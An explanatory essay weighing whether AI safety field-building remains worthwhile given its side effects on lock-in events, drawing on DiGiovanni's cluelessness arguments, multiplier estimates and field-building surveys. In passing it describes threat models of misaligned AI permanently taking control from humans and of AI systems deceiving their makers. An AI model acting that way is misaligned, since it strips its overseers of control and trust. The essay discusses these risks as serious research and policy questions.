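# Does building capacity for AI safety remain a good strategy once its unintended effects on lock-in events are counted?

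## Capacity-building, lock-in events and off-target effects

Capacity-building for AI safety means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people to work on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A training programme for researchers is the usual example. Its organisers might pick thirty graduates in mathematics or computer science, pair each with an experienced mentor, pay the graduates for three months, and hope that most will stay in the field.

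The organisers of an AI safety training programme want more people, a few years from now, to be able to tell whether an AI system is dangerous and know what to do about it. Their programme may have other effects too. Some graduates may join AI companies and end up making the systems more capable. Publicity about the dangers of powerful AI may persuade an investor or a defence ministry that powerful AI is worth having. Someone who would have worked on pandemics may work on AI instead. If a few graduates reach senior positions in a company or a government, their politics and loyalties could matter a lot at a moment when AI concentrates power. These unintended effects belong in an assessment of the programme, and some of them could influence events that no one could later reverse.

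### Capacity-building and direct intervention

Capacity-building, in the broad sense, means adding people, money, knowledge or influence that let others, or oneself later, do more about a problem. Field-building is the part of this work that recruits, trains and connects people for a field. Direct intervention is work that tries to change an outcome itself, such as developing a technique for detecting deception in a language model or passing a law that requires companies to test their models before release.

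Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *4. Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness*, describes capacity-building slightly more narrowly, as aiming to increase the influence of future agents who share one's values. The examples include what DiGiovanni calls "high-footprint" work, which visibly changes the world, such as movement-building and gaining influence over how companies and governments develop AI. They also include "low-footprint" work, such as saving money or doing research that one shares only selectively. Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, defends capacity-building against DiGiovanni and speaks of "flexible resources", mainly money and people, which better-informed successors can use for whatever then looks most worth doing.

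The difference between building capacity and acting directly is a matter of degree. A professor who publishes a method for testing AI systems and trains six doctoral students in the process does both. A bill on AI testing is meant to achieve a specific outcome, but legislators also learn how the technology works from the hearings, and they keep that knowledge even if the bill fails. Someone who takes a senior post at an AI company gains influence for later and also starts making decisions right away. A rough test is to ask how much of the expected benefit would remain if nobody ever used the added people, money, knowledge or influence. Most of the benefit of the professor's published method would remain, but hardly any of the benefit from the thirty graduates would.

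### What a lock-in event is

A lock-in event is an event after which some feature of the long-run future is very hard to change. More precisely, *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines a feature as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. Uncertainty here refers, rather than to anyone's actual ignorance, to what would remain for an observer who had watched millions of civilisations like this one but still could not predict such things as the weather.

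They prefer this to the definition in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), where key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change, because that wording doesn't specify who is unable to change them. For example, if an AI system's makers have built it to dislike a certain change, it is unclear whether the change is impossible or the system will just never make it. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes a first guess about the ideal society from a people who have reflected for centuries and are unlikely to change their minds. *What is lock-in?* collects further definitions, including an earlier one by Riedel, in which values are locked in once a single AI-based decision-maker with unchanging values stands at the top of the world order. Riedel's earlier definition covers only values, so it would exclude human extinction.

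Extinction is the clearest lock-in event on the broader definition. Another is permanent human disempowerment, in which AI systems with their own goals take control from humans and never lose it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also give an example that involves neither a catastrophe nor a ruler. Many independent groups set out to settle space in different directions, and once they have left, no authority can ever again coordinate them all.

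Lock-in could be good. For example, people might want to make basic rights permanent, or to build institutions that only democratic votes and moral reflection can change. Lock-in could also be gradual. A regime could make itself secure for a few decades, use that time to make itself secure for a few centuries, and so on, and there might be no single date on which the future became fixed. In that case, the lock-in "event" would be a period, and small influences throughout it could affect the outcome.

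### How AI could make lock-in possible

Political orders have so far been short-lived. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Regimes have ended when foreign armies defeated them, when a leader died and the successor thought differently, when a new technology favoured new values, or when the soldiers their rulers depended on turned against them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove each of these causes. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

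The argument starts with the preservation of goals. Writing preserves little of what people valued, because nobody can now ask the Bible's writers what they would think of a moral problem raised by a new technology. An artificial mind that had learned its founders' views in detail could answer such questions, and computers can copy and store such a mind exactly. Random faults are manageable. If an institution keeps several copies of the same data and uses the majority version, the chance that random local damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The same method works for calculation, where machines run each part several times and pass on the most common answer. To keep the error rate constant over *w* operations, the total amount of computing has to grow only in proportion to *w* log *w*. If copies were kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe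 or a deliberate act could erase the goals.

Someone has to act on stored goals, and rulers have always had to rely on officials and soldiers with wishes of their own. AI systems could take over that work if their makers can give them the intended goals (the alignment problem) and those goals do not drift as the systems learn. The three authors suspect that enough time and effort would solve the alignment problem. They propose several safeguards against drift. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no time to change. It could also put the same question to many copies with slightly different histories and take a vote, and frequently reset systems that do routine work to a tested state.

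An institution of this kind would still face outside enemies. If it began with uncontested military and economic power, it could build far more loyal AI systems than any opponent, and watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for space. Spare supplies in many places, and energy sources that do not need sunlight, would let it survive natural disasters. On this account, only alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources or some upheaval of the universe would limit how long it could last.

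The argument implies that training people in AI safety could also make lock-in easier. These people are trying to solve the alignment problem, and a government or company would need a solution to build an institution whose aims never change. But if developers keep building more capable systems without solving the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI could end up ruling the world, which would also be a lock-in event.

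### Doubts about lock-in

The three authors discuss what is feasible here and say little about how likely it is. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by giving up growth and new technology. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years. They think the case that it could preserve information and defend itself against enemies is solid, but they are less certain that AI systems would keep their goals. Human values appear to be spread over many habits and intuitions, and if the values of AI systems are too, new experiences might shift them. The authors know of no argument that rules out every source of drift.

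Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays rest partly on lock-in, but he lists it among their weakest points. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. *AGI and Lock-in* partly fills that gap, but it also sets out rival views of the future that a sceptic could hold. On some of these views, the outcome is already settled, because evolutionary pressure will eventually favour whoever reproduces fastest or because moral reflection will lead every civilisation to the same goal. On another, the choices of intelligent beings stay unpredictable forever. Lock-in may also be politically unlikely, because perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that they could not later change themselves.

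These are serious doubts about permanent values and permanent regimes. They apply much less to extinction, whose permanence does not depend on error-correcting computers. A sceptic about value lock-in therefore still has at least one lock-in event to worry about, and a training programme could make extinction more or less likely.

### Off-target effects and the malaria charity

People often compare strategies with uncertain results by their expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives, so it ranks above saving four for certain. The debate about lock-in adds an impartial standpoint, from which every being's welfare counts equally, wherever and whenever that being lives. From this standpoint, most of what is at stake in any decision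 may lie in the future, because the future may be very long.

An off-target effect is a good or bad effect of a strategy on something the strategy does not aim to change. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a campaign to help the United States win the race to build advanced AI. The campaign might strengthen liberal democratic values, as intended, but also raise the risk that someone builds AI with the wrong goals.

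DiGiovanni's most frequent comparison comes from outside AI. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets and saves lives. The people who survive go on to work, vote, move and have children, which slightly changes population, growth and politics, and perhaps the chance that humanity survives the next few centuries. To use invented numbers, if the future could hold 10¹⁶ people and a donation changes the probability of extinction by one part in a trillion (10⁻¹²), the expected effect is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10,000 lives, far more than the nets save. Nobody knows whether the donation raises or lowers that probability. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), on which DiGiovanni draws here, describes the "overwhelming importance and inscrutability" of such indirect effects. In a forum comment, DiGiovanni says that the donation seriously harms some people who may live in the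 far future and benefits others, and that there is no telling how the two balance.

One reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, cites the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that any action might do great harm in obscure ways but might also do unexpected good, so we can go back to relying on the effects we can estimate. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the net direction is no reason to treat the two sides as exactly equal. People have reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and each new discovery shifts the balance between them. This answer works better for effects about which there is some evidence than for pure accidents, such as which children are born because a donor stopped at a shop.

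In August 2026 DiGiovanni applied the comparison with malaria bed nets to capacity-building, whose off-target effects on lock-in events may outweigh its intended effects, much as the far-future effects of bed nets outweigh the lives saved. Unlike bed net distribution, a safety programme deals directly with the people who build and regulate AI. Its effects on lock-in events are therefore probably larger for the same money, but some are also easier to trace, since one can at least find out where its graduates went to work. So the comparison is better evidence that off-target effects are large than that nobody can assess them.

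### Unawareness

People can still calculate expected values under ordinary uncertainty. A gambler does not know how a die will fall but can list the six results. Unawareness, by contrast, means having failed to conceive of some possible outcomes, or having conceived of them only coarsely. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might want superhuman AI as soon as possible to cure diseases, and their calculation would omit the consideration that might reverse the answer. Even an outcome someone has thought of is hard to value if they conceive of it only coarsely. "Benevolent humans settle space" covers a vast range of futures, some splendid and some perhaps terrible, and calculating an expected value requires a single number for all of them.

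According to DiGiovanni, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill see no fundamental difference between the two cases, because people lack information in both and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni responds that a trade-off needs items on both sides, and that impartial values attach to detailed outcomes, which nobody can specify. Any single number for such a heading would then be arbitrary. DiGiovanni concludes that, from the impartial standpoint, no one is justified in preferring any action to any other. Honesty, compassion and care for the people close to one keep whatever force they had, because the conclusion applies only to that standpoint.

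### Where the question comes from

The worry predates its application to AI safety. Greaves set out a version of it in the 2016 paper "Cluelessness", and Mogensen's paper used it to challenge the priorities of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, developed it in a 2025 series of essays, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. The third post (2 June 2025) argues that impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness. The fourth considers the strategies that effective altruists regard as safest under deep uncertainty, including capacity-building, and concludes that none avoids the problem.

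The series drew little public response for a year, according to *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026). The competition invited people to attack a premise of the argument, attack the inference, or accept the conclusion and say what an altruist should do next. Macroscopic Ventures, a grantmaker, funded the prizes, including up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry. Will Aldred and Toby Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report 76 entries. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won, and Vinding shared second place. The judges did not award the large prize, and the essays had not significantly changed their minds. The judges' unchanged views are weak evidence for the argument, because the three judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, the lead author of one of the background pieces.

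Vinding's essay recommends capacity-building as one of the best-supported strategies available. The comments beneath it, from August 2026, contain the most direct exchange on the subject so far. DiGiovanni objected that capacity-building is no more robust than trying to influence lock-in events directly, and Vinding replied that one strategy can be better than another without being robust. People deciding where to give money or spend their careers still need to know whether building capacity for AI safety is better than working on lock-in events directly, or than doing neither, once its unintended effects on those events are counted.

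## The case for building capacity in AI safety

People who favour capacity-building give three main arguments. First, one capable recruit may do far more work than the recruiter could have done in the time it took to find them. Second, people in the future will know more than we do and could make better decisions, if someone leaves them the means to act. Third, a well-meaning person two centuries ago would probably have done best by promoting peace and careful thought, which suggests doing something similar today. The arguments rest on different premises, so someone could accept one and reject the others.

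### The multiplier

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) gives the multiplier argument in its simplest form. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work. Suppose someone can spend a little time either doing safety research or persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. Persuading the friend almost doubles what the person achieves in a lifetime, because it adds a whole second career and takes only a little time from the first.

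As Bergal notes, this depends on how good the person's own work would have been, and on how easily talented people change careers. It also depends on what the friend would have done anyway. In an invented example, organisers and mentors together spend two working years on a programme that trains thirty graduates, and a year later eighteen of the thirty work in AI safety. If each stays for five years, the programme seems to have turned two years of work into ninety, a multiplier of 45. But if twelve of the eighteen would have joined the field without the programme, it added only six people and thirty years of work. If the recruits also do half as much useful work per year as the organisers would have done, those thirty years are worth fifteen of the organisers' own, and the multiplier falls to 7.5.

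In general, the multiplier is *N* × (*a* − *b*) × *T* × *k* / *C*, where *N* is the number of people trained, *a* the share who join the field, *b* the share who would have joined anyway, *T* the years each one stays, *k* the quality of their work relative to the organisers', and *C* the years that organisers and mentors put in. The argument can hold even if the estimates are cut sharply. With the numbers above, bringing in one person who would not otherwise have joined would make up for the time organisers and mentors put in.

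The multiplier in the example is more sensitive to how many useful years recruits have, and drops to 1.5 if they have one instead of five. One reader of Bergal's post expects AI to outperform top experts by 2028, and guesses that half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Someone replied beneath the post that many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter thinks most of the field's influence comes from helping people understand the risks, so falling behind AI at research would matter less.

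The example leaves out some other corrections. People who would have joined anyway may join sooner, which adds to the benefit. If a recruit takes a job that someone else would have filled, the gain is only the difference between the two candidates. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that this difference is often large, because few of the hundreds of applicants for some jobs have what employers want. Recruits also give up whatever they would have done instead. A commenter on Bergal's post asks why someone with ten years' experience of feeding homeless people should move into AI safety.

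More fundamentally, the multiplier applies to harm as well as good. If the recruits' work makes a catastrophe more likely, 7.5 times as much of it is worse than one unit. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and says that anyone who thinks most current AI safety work is harmful has a valid reason to avoid field-building, or to build up only the parts they believe in. So someone who doubts that direct work on lock-in events does more good than harm needs a different reason to value capacity, one that holds even when nobody yet knows what to do with it.

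### Leaving decisions to better-informed successors

In *We can probably influence the far future*, a post on his blog Rational Altruist, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) responds to people who doubt that anyone can have a predictable influence on the far future. His argument only requires a good chance that we will get an opportunity for such influence at some point. If we have that chance, anything that improves our capacity in the meantime, such as investing money, has an indirect but predictable effect, because it lets us do more when the opportunity arrives.

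This requires the capacity to last until then, and its holders to recognise the opportunity and use it as we would wish. The opportunity must also come before a lock-in event closes it off. Christiano had already discussed one of the difficulties in 80,000 Hours' *Influencing the Far Future* (2013). If the greatest dangers are ones that humans create, more capacity helps only if it lets people solve problems faster than they make them. He suggests this could happen if the abilities we build are more useful for solving problems than for causing them, or if we strengthen communities that mostly solve them. He adds that if most people's goals broadly agree with ours, bad outcomes come disproportionately from mistakes, so better reasoning and planning should improve the future.

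That last step is less convincing for AI than for most things. A company or government racing to build powerful AI could reason well, pursue its own interests competently, and still impose a risk that everyone else would reject. The case for AI safety programmes therefore rests more on the two suggestions about choosing abilities and communities. Skill at testing a model for deception fits the description fairly well. But general skill at training large models is useful to both sides, and some people who learn it through safety programmes go to work for AI companies.

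Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, calls the strategy "punting" the hard questions to future generations. He gives the example of Socrates, who could not have worked out whether the Higgs boson exists but could have helped later physicists find out by encouraging people to think. Tomasik expects discoveries in physics, neuroscience and the study of values to radically change our views of how to act.

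He thinks the biggest danger is that our successors will not care about what we care about. Selection pressure will probably make them intelligent, but we would endorse only a tiny part of the huge range of values they could have, even after long reflection. He therefore wants "more wisdom", including ethical reflection and cooperation, rather than simply more intelligence. He also warns against a sudden growth of knowledge in which one party overrides what everyone else values. A field that trained excellent engineers but taught them nothing about power or ethics would not satisfy him.

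People with unusual values have an extra reason for doubt. Tomasik's example is negative utilitarians, who care mainly about reducing suffering. If a wiser humanity chose to spread life through space, and suffering with it, they might regret having made it wiser. He still thinks they would probably gain, since wiser people may feel more sympathy for a minority's concerns and are more likely to see the advantage of compromise. But he is less confident of this for them than for the majority.

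The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar recommendation in his 2014 talk *Crucial considerations and wise philanthropy*, by considering how often a new argument reverses an old conclusion. He imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The main effect might be to bring forward advanced AI, and if that is dangerous, the mailing list may have made the world worse in expectation. One of his tentative remedies is to build civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, with less emphasis on gaining powers and more on the tendency to use them well. He calls this vague and admits that a later discovery could show it to be wrong, though it seemed to him a reasonable guess. He also favoured faster growth of the effective altruism movement, which he called "robustly good".

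Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill set out this argument most clearly in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They suppose, for the sake of argument, that on present information no direct attempt to improve the far future beats the best ways of helping people now, but that with enough further information at least one very probably would. Society could then fund research to identify that attempt. This "meta-option" could have far greater expected benefits than helping people now, provided that later governments or philanthropists take notice of the findings. Saving money for later could work in a similar way.

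Suppose a funder has to choose between two AI policies, one worth +100 and the other −100 (all numbers here are invented). The funder cannot tell which is which, so choosing now has an expected value of zero. A successor who has watched AI develop for a few more years would pick the better policy 80% of the time, so leaving the choice to that successor has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

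Suppose there is a 70% chance that the successor shares the funder's values and uses the new information, a 20% chance that they ignore it and choose at random, and a 10% chance that they want the opposite of what the funder wants. The value falls to 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.1 × 60 = 36. If there is also an even chance that a lock-in event settles the matter before the successor can act, the value halves to 18, which is still positive. But this calculation assumes that building capacity has no effect on the lock-in event itself. A side effect worth less than −18 would make the total negative.

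### DiGiovanni's formal version

DiGiovanni's 2025 essay on cause prioritisation, which treats capacity-building as one of six responses to unawareness, states the deference argument formally. Call what we do now *s*, and what a successor will do as a result *s′*. Our evidence about the far future is too thin to single out one set of probabilities, so DiGiovanni works with the set *P* of all the probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out, the admissible distributions. Each member of the set is a *p*. The successor has beliefs of their own, *q*. In slightly simplified notation, the definition is:

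*u*(*s*) = EV(*s′*; *q*)

This is the expected value of the successor's action, using our values and the successor's beliefs. We do not know which action the successor will take, so we average *u*(*s*) over the possibilities, weighting each by how likely it is under our own *p*. If we write that average as Eₚ[*u*(*s*)], the claim is:

EV(*s*; *p*) ∝ Eₚ[*u*(*s*)], for every *p* in *P*

In words, the expected value of our current action is proportional to how good we expect our successor's action to look, judged by our values but with the successor's knowledge. This has to hold under every distribution the evidence allows. The argument also assumes that we can estimate the right-hand side reasonably well, and that capacity-building tends to make it large and positive.

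Proportionality is a demanding premise because the right-hand side includes only what the successor does. Every other consequence of recruiting people, including any effect on how soon AI becomes dangerous, has to be negligible or proportional to that. None of the earlier writers claims this much, and DiGiovanni acknowledges that not all of them were trying to answer the problem of unawareness. Greaves and MacAskill need only that, on reasonable estimates, the gain through successors outweighs the other effects. That is easier to believe, but it requires estimates that someone can defend, and DiGiovanni denies that anyone can.

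The result of the formula also depends heavily on who the successor is. Tomasik has in mind a distant generation, which may know vastly more than we do but may also have drifted far from our values. In AI safety, the successors may be this year's trainees a few years from now. They will probably still share most of their teachers' concerns, which makes the premise about values safer, but they will have learned less than a distant generation would. By 2030 they should know much more about whether AI systems deceive their makers, but they may be hardly better than we are at judging how good it would be for humans to settle the galaxy. Deferring to near successors therefore helps more with deciding how to prevent a particular lock-in event than with judging what the long-run future would be worth.

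### The altruist of 1800

Tomasik also imagines an effective altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of modern economics, game theory, biology or computing. If this person had tried to pick the specific issue that would matter most centuries later, he would almost certainly have been wrong. But he might have correctly guessed the importance of world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom, and institutions that benefit everyone. Promoting these may have been close to the best thing he could do, and Tomasik infers that doing so may be among the best options now.

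The inference, which DiGiovanni calls "meta-extrapolation", works only if past success carries over to the present problem. One takes a class of past problems in which people were unaware of important considerations, works out how well each type of strategy did on average, and assumes that the difference in how well two strategies do today is proportional to the difference between their types in the past.

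DiGiovanni accepts that this is some evidence but considers it weak. Peace and reflection helped people over the next two centuries for reasons we can understand, because economic and social forces acting on human biology still determined how well human lives went. But the welfare of all sentient beings over the whole future may depend on quite different things, such as how superintelligent systems settle space.

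The choice of goals also matters. Someone in 1800 who aimed to save immortal souls would consider modern philosophy a disaster. Even by Tomasik's standard, the record is mixed. DiGiovanni points out that twentieth-century dictators also reflected on ambitious philosophical ideas, and that stable, prosperous societies built factory farms.

DiGiovanni rejects the argument that weak evidence is better than none and should at least break a tie, on the grounds that the options are not tied. Someone might be unable to say whether a career in medicine or in music would be better for them. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for the musician would decide the matter, but it plainly does not. DiGiovanni considers the historical evidence for capacity-building similarly small compared with the uncertainty about everything else. This argument works only if the other considerations are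 that hard to weigh.

Greaves and MacAskill give a less encouraging historical example. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, when helping science advance would have done far more good. Greaves and MacAskill use this example to illustrate unawareness, but medieval missionaries were also building capacity, though the wrong kind by modern standards, because spreading a faith increases the number of people who share one's values.

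Both cases suggest that the historical argument supports broad improvements in how people think and cooperate more than it supports recruitment for a particular field. A programme that trains people to find deception in language models looks more like the specific bet that Tomasik expected his altruist to get wrong. But the two centuries after 1800 are a fair comparison for part of what AI safety aims to do. Preventing an AI catastrophe in the next few decades depends heavily on politics, institutions and human error, which people can learn about from history.

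### Whether programmes change careers

Most of the evidence on field-building concerns whether it brings people into the field. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, whose 11 staff make up a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, gave away over $150 million in 2025. In 2020 and 2023 the team surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff of safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. It asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career.

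Of the 329 respondents in 2023, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named an effective altruism conference. The writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, came next with 11%. Far fewer respondents named training programmes. Six named MATS, which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, though the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new.

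Bergal concedes that these figures may be skewed. The team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building, and people recruited that way would be more likely to name those organisations. Respondents also knew that the funder was running the survey, which may have reminded them of its grantees. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data. It would be harder to correct for the absence of people the survey never reached, such as students who attended a university group, disliked it and went elsewhere.

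Even an accurate report of what influenced someone doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. The testimonials in Bergal's post, which she admits she picked partly for effect, show how much the difference made by these influences varies. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, says it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance, and says a call with 80,000 Hours made him less perfectionist about choosing a safety career and introduced him to people in the field. But Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker, guesses that without her friends at Oxford she would have become seriously interested in AI safety about six months later. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker, says a grant and a fellowship were very important, but thinks he would probably have ended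 up in AI governance anyway. Brewer and Hazell could both truthfully list these influences in a survey, yet in the earlier example they would count mainly as people who joined sooner.

The best-known figures on a single programme are for BlueDot Impact, which has run AI safety courses since 2021. According to 80,000 Hours, it has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of these nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot, which has a staff of seven, would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a full count would have to account for people who later leave the field, alumni who have yet to take a role, and the work of course facilitators who are not on the staff.

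The 10% is an assumption. If the true figure were 1%, BlueDot would have added about ten careers. At five years each, those careers would total fifty years of work, compared with thirty-five for seven staff working for five years, and facilitators' time could use up the difference. The count of roles is also hard to reconcile with the same guide's estimate of "over a thousand" people in the whole field in 2025, which would make almost everyone in it a BlueDot alumnus. The two counts presumably use different dates or different definitions of an AI safety role.

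### Growth of the field

That total had grown from a few dozen people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017. Some of the growth came from the surge of interest in AI that followed large language models. 80,000 Hours doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment, but it cites the Coefficient Giving survey as evidence, so the two sources are not independent. Coefficient Giving also funds both 80,000 Hours and BlueDot. Nobody can observe how large the field would be today without the programmes, but it is hard to believe that they made no difference when so many people describe specific events that changed their plans.

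The number of people training in AI safety now exceeds the field's recent size. Kairos and Constellation, which run training programmes in the field, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and only around 300 will complete fellowships of other kinds. Many of the 2,000 may not find a research job. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. An extra organiser may now contribute considerably more than an extra trainee, so the average results of past grants are a poor guide to what the next grant will achieve.

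The figures also don't show that field-building is a better use of talent than direct work. Bergal believes many recent hires at safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining a capacity-building organisation, but says she has no rigorous way to compare the two. When she began making grants in 2021, she thought the capacity-building team was several times, perhaps ten times, as effective as the technical safety team, but she says opportunities in technical work have since become much better. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her that MATS looks "at the very least competitive" with Redwood as a way of producing safety research, and that it is very unclear which approach is better.

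Bergal also recognises that capacity-building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor to effective altruist causes whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. Her best guess is that groups working on catastrophic risks have still done much more good than harm. This guess rests on her overall judgement of their history, since the survey asked people what had influenced their careers, not what effects their careers had had.

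For the career changes in these data to improve the long-run future, the people who made them have to do useful work, and that work has to change the chance or character of a lock-in event for the better. Suppose Hobbhahn is right that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Apollo's tests might lead companies to hold back dangerous models, or might reassure them enough to release more powerful ones sooner. Either could change the probability that humans permanently lose control to AI, and we could not learn which had happened by surveying Apollo's staff about their careers.

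## What it takes for a strategy to be robust, and why work on lock-in events may fail the test

Suppose two people have the same evidence about an AI safety group. One thinks its work probably makes a catastrophe less likely, while the other thinks it probably reassures AI companies into taking more risks. If both views are reasonable, it is hard to say that the evidence favours funding the group. A strategy is robust if it is better than the alternative under every reasonable set of assumptions about what we do not know. DiGiovanni argues that direct work on lock-in events fails this test. If so, capacity-building has a problem too, because many of the people safety programmes train will go on to do that work.

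### Admissible distributions and imprecise expected value

Suppose a donor who wants to reduce the risk from AI is considering two projects. One would develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems. The other is a campaign for a law that requires companies to get a licence before they train the largest systems. If the law passes, companies might comply and take more care, or they might move to countries with fewer rules. The donor knows how companies reacted to some past laws, but that doesn't settle what they would do this time. The donor could reasonably put the chance that most of them move at 20% or at 60%.

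Both figures therefore belong to admissible distributions, meaning those that the donor's evidence does not rule out. The table gives invented expected values for the donor's options under three admissible distributions, with the value of doing nothing set at zero.

| Strategy | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research on tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Licensing law | 8 | 3 | −4 |
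| Better-drafted licensing law | 9 | 4 | −3 |

Each column represents a complete set of beliefs. Someone with the beliefs in *p*₁ thinks companies will probably comply with the law, while someone with the beliefs in *p*₃ thinks many will move abroad.

The imprecise expected value of a strategy is the set of all its expected values under the admissible distributions. For the licensing law it is {8, 3, −4}. In DiGiovanni's view, this set is the most accurate answer available, because the evidence and the principles of good reasoning do not single out any number in it or in between. So on this view, the donor would not find a single right number with more thought.

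### Comparing strategies by maximality

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni compares strategies using a version of a rule called maximality, under which one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every admissible distribution. Research on tests is therefore better than doing nothing, since its expected values of 3, 2 and 1 are all above zero. The licensing law has a higher expected value than doing nothing under *p*₁ and *p*₂ but a lower one under *p*₃. The two options are therefore incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

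The comparison goes column by column. The better-drafted law is better than the original because it is one unit ahead whichever beliefs one holds, even though their ranges, −3 to 9 and −4 to 8, overlap almost completely.

The donor could try averaging the columns instead. With equal weights, the licensing law scores about 2.3 and the research 2, so the donor should campaign for the law. With half the weight on *p*₃ and a quarter on each of the others, the law scores 0.75 and the research 1.75, so the donor should fund the research. The answer depends on the weights, and DiGiovanni argues that nobody has a good reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

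Under maximality, a small improvement to one of two incomparable options can leave them incomparable. This insensitivity to small improvements is why an extra £100 a year would not settle the choice between medicine and music. Better drafting adds one unit to the licensing law's score, but the law is still not better than doing nothing, because its score under *p*₃ rises only from −4 to −3. An improvement of five units would be enough, since it would raise the worst score to 1.

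The research is better than doing nothing and the licensing law is not, but under maximality this gives the donor no reason to choose the research over the law, which does better under *p*₁ and *p*₂. So showing that a strategy is robustly better than doing nothing doesn't show that it is the best use of money.

DiGiovanni also points out that a good project can stop being robust because of what it prevents someone else from doing. Suppose the research project would hire the only person who could run the campaign for the law, and that the campaign would otherwise succeed. Funding the research then means losing the law, so the net value is 3 − 8 = −5 under *p*₁, 2 − 3 = −1 under *p*₂ and 1 − (−4) = 5 under *p*₃. The research is no longer better than nothing under all three distributions, even though the law it displaced was not robustly good either.

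Some critics object that a single extreme distribution can block a comparison under this rule. Two essays on the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) page criticize maximality in their titles.

### Why unawareness makes the set wide

So far the donor has faced ordinary uncertainty, since they can list what companies might do and could learn more by asking them. DiGiovanni extends the method to cases of unawareness, where people cannot list the possibilities in enough detail to value them, and calls the result unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV).

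To calculate a strategy's UEV, one first lists the broad outcomes one can think of, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and adds a "catch-all" for all other possible worlds. One then imagines more specific versions of each. For example, a misaligned AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave 1% for humans. Each version has a precise value, but there are several admissible ways to divide the probability between them. If the paperclip version were worth 0 and the other version 10 (invented values), the takeover would have an expected value of 2 with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and 8 with those probabilities reversed. The UEV is the set of expected values that results from doing this for every outcome.

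The catch-all is one reason DiGiovanni thinks these sets are wide. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that may be able to feel. They then learn that public sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for misaligned ones to take over, a danger they had not considered. They should probably become more pessimistic about the campaign, but it is unclear whether they should also expect undiscovered considerations to be mostly bad.

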